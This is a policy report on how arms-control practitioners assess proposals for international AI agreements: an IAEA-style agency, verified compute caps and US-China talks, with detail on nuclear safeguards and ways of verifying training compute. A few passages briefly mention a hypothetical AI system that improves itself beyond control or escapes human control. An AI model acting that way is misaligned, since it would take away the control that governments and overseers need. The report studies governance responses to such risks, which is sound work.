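# How arms-control and diplomatic practitioners judge proposals for international AI agreements

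## What has been proposed, and whose judgment is being asked for?

International AI agreements are commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their law, may develop and use AI. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Since 2021, and much more vocally since 2023, lawyers, company heads, campaigners and UN officials have proposed agreements that would do so, or would at least put the most capable systems under some international check. Many of these proposals borrow from arms control, the practice by which rival states limit their weapons and monitor one another. Arms-control practitioners include people who negotiated the treaties, ran the verification offices, or advised a government on whether the other side was cheating. This report covers their views of the AI proposals rather than those of AI researchers. Their views depend a good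 deal on the proposal.

Most of the debate concerns an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a ceiling on the computing power used in AI training (or a slowdown that each side can verify), and talks or agreements between the United States and China. These ideas overlap, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has suggested elements of all of them, but they would require very different commitments from states.

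### An agency like the IAEA

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its checks, known as safeguards, include declarations, material accounting, surveillance and inspection. The idea of an AI counterpart appeared in academic work before it entered politics. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor who was then dean of law at the National University of Singapore, sketched an "International Artificial Intelligence Agency". He started from the bargain behind the IAEA, in which states without the bomb gained access to nuclear technology and nuclear-armed states received assurances that their military lead would last for a while.

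Chesterman's proposed agency would police a short list of "red lines". States would give up weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and would agree not to develop AI systems that carry a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. They would also have to prevent the deployment of any system that cannot be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. He also suggested requiring states to report emergencies that threaten other countries, as they agreed to do for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, though he expected governments to keep quiet about a runaway system if they thought they might escape blame. For superintelligence, the most speculative danger, he asked only for agreement on the principle of human control and periodic reviews of whether research needs limits. States would remain responsible for enforcement.

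OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced efforts. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and projects below the threshold would be exempt. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict both deployment and security arrangements. Companies would first adopt elements of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then write it into law. A government that joined at the final stage would have to let foreign officials into some of the most valuable private laboratories on its territory and accept their decisions on what those laboratories may release.

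António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. On 12 June 2023, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he told reporters that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. He was less specific the following month at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The aviation body sets technical standards that governments then apply at home, while the climate panel assesses science and does not carry out inspections. An "IAEA for AI" modelled on the climate panel would require little more from member states than experts and money. In the same speech, Guterres gave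 reasons why the nuclear comparison is imperfect: powerful models are already in public hands, AI tools cross borders with very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

By 2026 industry proposals had moved away from the nuclear model, at least in their details. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Altman still said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for international coordination, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In July he called instead for a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes those words from his *Financial Times* article.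 The plan partly resembles the nuclear bargain, since access is the reward for joining, but SiliconANGLE's summary does not mention inspection. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), presented American state and federal rules as groundwork for the same framework.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, changed his position even more. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reports that in 2025 he wanted an international research centre like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and an oversight body like the IAEA. His plan of 14 July 2026 is instead modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first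 volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Models from any country would later have to pass the tests to enter the American market, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Three weeks after the plan, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

This plan needs almost nothing from foreign governments. The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* (2026) explains that prior agreement is considered unnecessary because other countries, perhaps one day including China, will comply to keep access to American technology and customers. The press called the proposed body a global watchdog, and its reach might become global. In arms-control terms, the plan is domestic regulation with foreign effects, since the United States would owe other states nothing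 in return. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has likewise proposed a national agency, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

In July 2026, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers opposed the retreat from a truly international body in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a reply to Altman. They argued that the technology matters too much for a few companies or a few powerful states to decide its direction, and they urged governments to start building an international agency through the UN. The slogan "IAEA for AI" now covers a treaty body with inspectors, a UN centre of expertise, and an American testing office, so a practitioner's objection to one may not apply to the others.

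### A compute cap or a verified slowdown

Other proposals try to limit the growth of AI capability directly. Compute is the amount of computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a chip. A compute cap would be an agreed ceiling on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a system. Compute is a practical target because data and algorithms are nearly impossible to control, while only a handful of companies make the chips that leading models require, as CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* explained in July 2023. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing resources interviewed for the article, described this form of governance only as "the best one we have available".

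The first campaign to reach a wide public began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause that included every key actor, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In May, OpenAI's leaders proposed a milder measure, a yearly limit on how fast the capability of the most advanced systems could grow, backed by an international organisation. They thought an outright stop was impractical because development costs fall every year, the number of builders is rising, and stopping would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

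Three years later, people inside the industry called for a means of stopping. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors, and staff at AI companies followed with a letter in July. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the conditions Anthropic set for any meaningful pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped". The company conceded that verification regimes such as the one for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had taken decades to build, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

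Gordon Goldstein, a former technology investor who writes on security for the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the analysis never mentions China. His objection extends to the role of governments, because in Anthropic's wording the laboratories are the parties that agree, stop and verify one another. No laboratory has the legal power to enter a rival's data centre in another country, and none can promise that a military programme in its own country has stopped too. Governments would have to provide both the access and the assurance. A state that accepted a compute cap would have to locate the large data centres on its territory, find out what chips they hold, forbid training runs above the cap, and give other parties a way to confirm that its companies and its own agencies comply. Goldstein adds that a pause would be enforceable only if monitoring reached into the chip supply chain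 and physical verification devices were in place.

How an agreement defines its threshold also affects how easily outsiders can verify compliance. They can estimate compute from chips, electricity and time. Hassabis prefers to define frontier models by their scores on selected tests, which avoids penalising harmless systems that need a lot of compute. But testing a model requires access to it, so a treaty based on test scores would need inspectors, or some trusted substitute, to handle the models themselves, which companies and governments most want to protect.

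Existing American controls on chip exports to China differ from these proposals, although people often mention them together, because they deny technology to a rival without its agreement. Supporters of a cap hope to use the same concentrated supply chain with the rival's consent.

### Talks and agreements between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, could also deal with each other directly, and this option has the widest range of possible commitments. Their officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Guterres had urged on the Security Council the year before. Talks require a delegation with a mandate to speak, and a hotline requires staff to answer it. Giving advance notice of a risky training run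 means revealing a little about one's plans. A mutual ceiling on training would require everything a compute cap does, and these two governments are the least inclined to open their laboratories to each other.

Some proposals would bring the United States and China into a larger body. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that OpenAI supported a formal international organisation led by the United States, with China as a member. It is hard to see why Beijing would join on those terms. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises the same doubt about an American standards body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, concludes from that summer's conferences that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions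 for AI governance.

### The vocabulary that negotiators bring

Arms-control practitioners use a few terms to judge such ideas. Verification means gathering evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. It usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of what it holds and where. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, the two sides exchanged such data twice a year. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility that the state has declared or that others suspect, and compare what they find with what the state reported. New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year.

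National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which can watch another country without entering its territory. From 1972 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in their treaties not to interfere with each other's systems. These systems work well for monitoring missile silos but less well for AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply but not the calculations inside.

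Practitioners distinguish verification from compliance assessment, which is the factual, legal and political judgment of whether the evidence shows a violation. Two governments can read the same inspection report and reach opposite conclusions, and a proposal that specifies excellent sensors may still leave open who decides whether a party has complied.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and another is a 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches. Such measures seldom need ratification, the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed. Ratification is an obstacle. In the United States it requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev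 signed in 1979, never obtained that consent, though both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits.

In an official dialogue, governments talk to each other. Participants in Track II talks hold no government office, though many once did, and they report informally to officials. They can explore concessions that no serving diplomat could mention, but they can't grant them.

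### Who has done this work

In this report, a practitioner is someone who has negotiated, verified or officially administered a security agreement, or who has taken part in official or unofficial US–China talks on AI. People who worked on nuclear treaties know what it takes to reach and police a binding agreement, but few of them have worked on AI. Participants in the AI talks know what Chinese and American officials will discuss, but those talks have produced no binding limit. The AI researchers, companies and policy groups that design the proposals are technical proposers, and most have neither kind of experience.

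| Person | Posts and dates | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kissinger (died 2023) | US national security adviser, 1969–75; secretary of state, 1973–77 | Negotiated the 1972 SALT I agreements with the Soviet Union |
| Rose Gottemoeller | Assistant secretary of state, 2009–14; under secretary for arms control, 2014–16; NATO deputy secretary general, 2016–19 | Chief US negotiator of New START |
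| Christopher Ford | Senior official in the State Department's verification and compliance bureau, 2003–06; assistant secretary for nonproliferation, 2018–21 | Compliance assessment and nonproliferation policy |
| Bonnie Jenkins | State Department coordinator for threat reduction, 2009–17; under secretary for arms control, 2021–25 | Administered arms-control policy; launched a US declaration on military AI in 2023 |
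| Patricia Lewis | Director of VERTIC, a British verification institute, to 1997; director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 1997–2008 | Verification research and advice to negotiators |
| William Potter | Founding director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, from 1989 | National delegations to Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings since 1995 |
| Ian Stewart | Former UK Ministry of Defence official; later head of the Martin Center's Washington office | Export controls and counter-proliferation |
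| Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center | White House and State Department technology officials, 2024 | Led the US side in the Geneva AI talks |
| Yang Tao | Head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, 2024 | Led the Chinese side in the Geneva AI talks |
| Fu Ying | Chinese vice foreign minister, 2010–13 | Track II talks on AI with American former officials |

These people have different kinds of experience. Kissinger negotiated at the highest level and left the detail to delegations. Ford, in the verification and compliance bureau, dealt with what happens after signature, when a government must say whether a partner has cheated. Lewis and Potter are borderline practitioners because both have spent most of their careers in research institutes, though Lewis ran a UN body that serves negotiators and Potter has attended negotiations. Stewart has worked on stopping the trade in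 sensitive goods, which is closer to chip controls than to missile treaties.

Much of what the press presents as the arms-control view of AI comes from people who are not negotiators. Chesterman is a scholar of international law. CyberScoop's 2023 article, whose headline raises the question of a treaty, relies on Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI; Robert Trager, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles; Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University who then sat on OpenAI's board; Carl Robichaud, who helped run a philanthropic programme on nuclear and existential risk; and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Scharre had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, which is government experience but not treaty experience. Trager told CyberScoop that great powers have never agreed to limit a technology they saw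 as vital to their security and for which they had no military substitute. He may well be right, but this is a scholar's historical generalisation and deserves testing as such, without the deference due to a negotiator's first-hand account.

Serving officials are a separate case. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser whose field was cybersecurity, was stating government priorities when she told the same magazine that the Biden administration would deal with present abuses of AI before longer-term international efforts.

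Only a handful of practitioners have worked through an AI proposal at length in print, compared with dozens of scholars and AI specialists. Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, published an essay on AI arms control in October 2023. Kissinger died weeks later, so he never saw the plans of 2026. Stewart wrote a short article in 2023 on the IAEA comparison. Gottemoeller, who has the most directly relevant negotiating record of the living people in the table, teaches treaty verification at Stanford. Her Stanford profile, *Rose Eilene Gottemoeller*, lists publications on nuclear deterrence, nuclear arms control and science diplomacy, none with AI in the title.

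## Would an agency modelled on the IAEA work for AI?

Ian Stewart and Patricia Lewis, both listed in the table above, rejected the comparison with the IAEA in June 2023. Much of their case concerns how the agency checks nuclear material, which is more like auditing a bank than hunting for bombs.

### How safeguards work

IAEA safeguards, like New START verification, start with a declaration. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires the government to declare all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The government also gives the IAEA the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material enters, moves and leaves. The IAEA tells governments in its guide on providing information that it bases its verification work on these declarations.

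Inspectors then take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Suppose a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If the inspectors measure 109 kg, they have to work out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a diversion, the agency's term for removing material from peaceful use. Statistical tests help them decide. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. It plans its sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance, and 20 per cent where it accepts less.

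The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material matters. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. How quickly inspectors must notice a loss depends on the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon if it had already prepared everything else. Detection should take roughly as long as conversion, and the agency bases its timeliness goals on this principle, using rounded figures.

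| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

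For metal, the one-month goal is looser than the principle, which implies about ten days. The quantities are also partly a matter of policy. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Because the agency is chronically short of money, member states treat any change as a political question.

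Accounting has limits at large plants. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To cover this gap, the IAEA uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras, which record what moved between visits. A determined state can still tamper with the equipment, falsify its records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. The IAEA plans its checks with these tricks in mind.

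None of this helps much if the state builds a second, secret plant. Iraq did so in the late 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of special equipment, and opens more places to inspectors. With this extra information and access, the agency can sometimes vouch for all of a state's nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of 137 states with a protocol. For 61 others, and for 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could reach that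 conclusion only for the material they had declared.

### What states get in return

States without nuclear weapons accept this intrusion and give up the right to acquire such weapons as their side of the bargain that Chesterman took as his starting point. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made that bargain binding. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA delivers part of what these states were promised through its Technical Cooperation Programme, which supplies technology, material and training to members that meet their safeguards obligations.

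The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have voluntary offer agreements instead. Each state gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The inspectors' only general objective is to detect whether the state withdraws material from the chosen sites in ways the agreement does not allow. They do not look for a hidden weapons programme, because the treaty does not bar these states from having nuclear weapons.

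The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both on that list, so an exact copy of the IAEA would exempt the states with the most advanced laboratories from inspection. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was aimed at those laboratories, so it would require both countries to accept from an international body what neither has accepted for its nuclear arsenal. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it binds all its members, including the five nuclear powers, to the same rules. But its members had agreed to abolish the weapons it covers, whereas no government is offering to abolish advanced AI.

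An AI agency would also need something to offer the other states. Altman's 2026 forum would reward members with access to the technology, but that access is worth less when anyone can download a capable model for free, as several companies already allow.

### The objections of June 2023

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) concluded that verification on the IAEA's pattern would not work for AI. Lewis was then running the international security programme at Chatham House, the London policy institute, and had once directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, where Yasmin Afina is a researcher. They argued that a nuclear weapon requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium, so anyone who can deny a state these materials can stop it from building one. The materials also have signatures that inspectors can measure, so a tiny trace found on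 a routine visit may expose secret work. They saw nothing comparable in AI, which is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", spreads through open-source release, and is meant for mass use.

The argument is strongest for AI that has already been built. Afina and Lewis conceded that training can require heavy investment and very powerful supercomputers, but they didn't ask whether inspectors could be useful at that stage. Nuclear safeguards also concentrate on the difficult step, obtaining the material.

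Their other objection was about the danger itself. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA and the treaties. They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI, and that talk of one drew attention away from the harm existing systems were doing to minorities and people in developing countries.

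Stewart, the former British defence official, made the second point more narrowly in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepted that AI might be able to destroy the world but observed that nobody had established a credible way it would do so. He concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of his article, adds that private companies dominate AI and that AI, unlike nuclear material, offers nothing tangible to safeguard.

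History only partly supports Stewart. The danger was plain in 1946, but the first American plan for international control of atomic energy failed because the Soviet Union opposed it. The IAEA was founded eleven years later, during what Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, notes was a tense phase of the Cold War. Agreement about a threat may be necessary, but it wasn't enough, and rivalry between the great powers did not make an agency impossible.

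Afina and Lewis proposed alternatives. For products, they looked to the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and a risk assessment before each launch. They also thought the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed was worth studying. At the international level, they wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to collect evidence that governments could share. It could perhaps sit within the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules for radio. Stewart advised finding the specific paths to catastrophe before designing controls.

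Some of this has since happened. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI, and Hassabis's 2026 plan, which includes tests before release, is closer to drug approval than to IAEA safeguards. But a company seeks approval when it wants to sell something, and the dangers that worry the laboratories most, such as a system that improves itself beyond control, could arise before any release. A military programme might never seek approval.

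### What the inspectorates have said

People who have run nuclear safeguards have published very little on the comparison with AI. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in 2026 that "Without verification, any agreement is no agreement", but he was talking about a possible deal between the United States and Iran, The Jerusalem Post reported. Olli Heinonen, who spent 27 years at the agency, the last five as head of its safeguards department (38 North, *Olli Heinonen*), called the IAEA "A Technical Organization With a Political Body" in the title of an essay (Heinonen, 2016). That would be a fair warning to anyone designing an AI agency, but his subject was nuclear. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), a history of safeguards, is also about nuclear verification.

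The IAEA itself is interested in AI as a tool. At its *Emerging Technologies Workshop* in Vienna, safeguards staff discussed how to use AI in their work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the chemical weapons treaty, held a 2024 conference in Rabat on using AI to help implement the treaty. The practitioners' case against an "IAEA for AI" therefore comes from two people who worked near the inspectors, in research and in export control. It would carry more weight if a former head of safeguards had made or contested it.

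### How well the objections have lasted

The claim that AI gives inspectors nothing physical to inspect has held up worst. David Backovsky, a security analyst, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, both at the Hertie School in Berlin, gave the basic reply soon afterwards in *Going Nuclear?*. They pointed out that all computing takes time, space and energy, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resembled controls on nuclear equipment. Technical proposals have since built on this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate of AI development" and argues that a verifier should therefore begin by establishing where they are.

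Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on new technologies at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn disagree in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They accept that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, but they consider chips a poor substitute for plutonium as a point of control. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China despite export controls, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware.

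Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as a cartel, which depends on keeping something from outsiders. Smuggling and Chinese production are problems for a cartel, but they do less damage to an agreement that includes China. Chinese factories would declare their output like everyone else, and a smuggled chip would be like undeclared uranium, a serious matter but one that inspectors know how to approach. Algorithmic progress is a harder problem. The significant quantities for uranium have stayed the same since 1980 because the physics of a bomb does not change, but a threshold for AI training would need regular revision. Moore's account of the quarrel over plutonium suggests that each revision would set off a dispute about who pays for the extra inspections.

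The objection about copying also holds. Inspectors may be able to detect a large training run, which takes weeks or months and a building full of chips, but the resulting model is a file that can be copied. Nuclear safeguards assume that a state that steals uranium still needs months of work, which gives other governments time to react. A stolen or leaked model allows no such delay. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a developer cannot take back an openly released model. Smaller systems make the problem harder. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some international AI agreements verifiable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

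Companies own many of the world's nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them because the state has promised access on their behalf. Private ownership of AI is therefore a weaker objection to a similar agency than it may seem. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI differs from nuclear technology because governments have no monopoly on the chips or the talent. In the 1950s the US government could trade nuclear technology for inspections because it controlled the technology. To make the same offer for AI, it would first have to bargain with American companies.

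The evidence on risk has changed most. Just over four months after Afina and Lewis wrote, governments including the United States and China acknowledged at the first AI Safety Summit that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. By June 2026 Anthropic, which sells AI itself, was asking for a verifiable way to stop development. Critics can no longer credibly dismiss the concern as speculation by people outside the field. Part of Stewart's condition remains unmet, since he asked for agreement on what the threat is as well as on its credibility. Governments may use "AI risk" to mean terrorists using a chatbot, a rival's cyberweapons or a system that escapes human control, and each of these would require quite different inspectors.

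### Which tools would carry over

Krawec, a research fellow who had given a presentation on open-source collection for IAEA safeguards at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2025, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. For each, she considered how complex it would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She examined three in detail and took no position on whether the world should have an AI agency.

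| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High feasibility |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Companies publish more than the law requires, such as incidents and audit participation | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

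The first of these is a database that gathers news, trade announcements, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags for the countries they cover. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build an AI version soon, because it would need money but nobody's permission. She admits its coverage would be incomplete.

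Under the voluntary scheme, states give the IAEA information that their agreements do not require, such as data on exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of annually. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would have them add reports of misuse and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. All of this disclosure depends on the companies' willingness, although she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

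An inventory listing itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart would list chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and companies would submit it confidentially. Krawec rates the AI version low because no existing authority could demand it.

Krawec's ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, and the easier tools would generally prove less. The database and the voluntary reports would seldom reveal what a government or company is trying to hide. Nuclear accounting depends on the inventory, which is the only one of these tools that requires an agency. Krawec explains that the IAEA's method works because analysts check open sources, state reports and inspection results against one another. Without an obligatory declaration, much of that checking would be impossible. Even a complete inventory would do less for AI than for uranium, because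 a chip looks the same whether it has trained a permitted model or a forbidden one, and inspectors would have to examine what it computed to find out.

Krawec also recommends an international research programme on verification, possibly within the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments now attached to the OECD. The partnership's early record is discouraging. Bryson was one of its first experts, nominated by Germany, and she and Backovsky report that the Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that kept the partnership away from policy norms. The terms also exclude national defence. For the partnership's first three years, the steering committee did not allow the experts to study governance.

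### Detection and its consequences

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after the IAEA and the OPCW caught violators, a situation an AI agency could also face if its tools worked. Akash Wasil, an analyst at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, came to AI policy from mental health research, so he argues from the historical record rather than his own experience.

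Informants revealed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency can't punish violators, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and negotiations led to an agreement that took effect in 2016, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew two years later, and the deal lost much of its force. The decline has continued since Wasil wrote. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the IAEA has said it cannot give an assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran resolves outstanding questions. By 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, inspectors had been unable to reach several key sites after military strikes.

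The chemical weapons cases went worse. In 2021 the OPCW found Syria in violation and suspended its privileges, but Russia, which has a veto, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation. In such cases members can request a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notice, but none had ever done so.

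Detection was still useful in Iran, where it started the pressure that produced a deal. A treaty without inspectors can do worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, a case included in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Wasil's cases show that an inspectorate's findings have effect only when powerful states want them to. This is a larger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the IAEA mostly inspects states without a Security Council veto, while the parties that matter most in AI, the United States and China, both have one. If an AI agency reported either of them to the Council, that state could block the response.

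Wasil does not rule out an agency, though he thinks it unrealistic to expect any country to comply indefinitely. He would judge an AI agreement by whether it lasts long enough for researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, to learn how to control very advanced systems. He mentions 10, 30 or 50 years as possible periods. By that standard, an agreement that collapsed as the Iran deal did could still have been worth making if the research was finished first.

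## Could a limit on training compute be checked without giving secrets away?

Wasil's cases begin after somebody has found a violation. Under a compute cap, finding one would be the hard part, because chips show no outward trace of what they have trained. Inspectors would have to work out what very large numbers of chips had been computing for months, in buildings that hold some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets and sometimes military ones.

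### What an inspector would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework to this problem. They are technical proposers, most of them at RAND, an American research institute. As with nuclear safeguards, a government that accepted a cap would start by declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and the big training runs under way. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each declared run matched the operator's description, that the same chips did no other work, and that no undeclared chips were running elsewhere. The IAEA failed at the nuclear equivalent of this last check in Iraq, where it did not find undeclared activity. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so all three need to be good.

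Baker and colleagues only considered violations that take thousands of high-end chips several months. Checking for smaller ones would intrude on ordinary computing, and those violations might be indistinguishable from measurement error. They identified six possible sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, sensors that measure things such as power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually use these to verify an agreement. But they say many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that a determined state could probably get around the equipment until research is much further along.

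### How ready the methods are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware methods for readiness, from those that states could use now to the purely speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings for the main methods are below, with what the other side would learn from each.

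| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2026 | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips a state has and who owns them | Near-term | The size of the national stock |
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | Usable now, for coarse detection | Little that it could not find out anyway |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site holds the chips declared | Usable now | Layout, equipment and spare capacity |
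| Cloud providers' usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Customers and project schedules |
| Cryptographic attestation | What software a chip ran | Needs research | Only the answer to the question, if the hardware is sound |
| Compute meter on the chip | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research | A number |

The methods that reveal the least secret information are also the least mature. Ansari similarly concludes that the tools treaties need most, on-chip meters and proofs of training, are not yet available.

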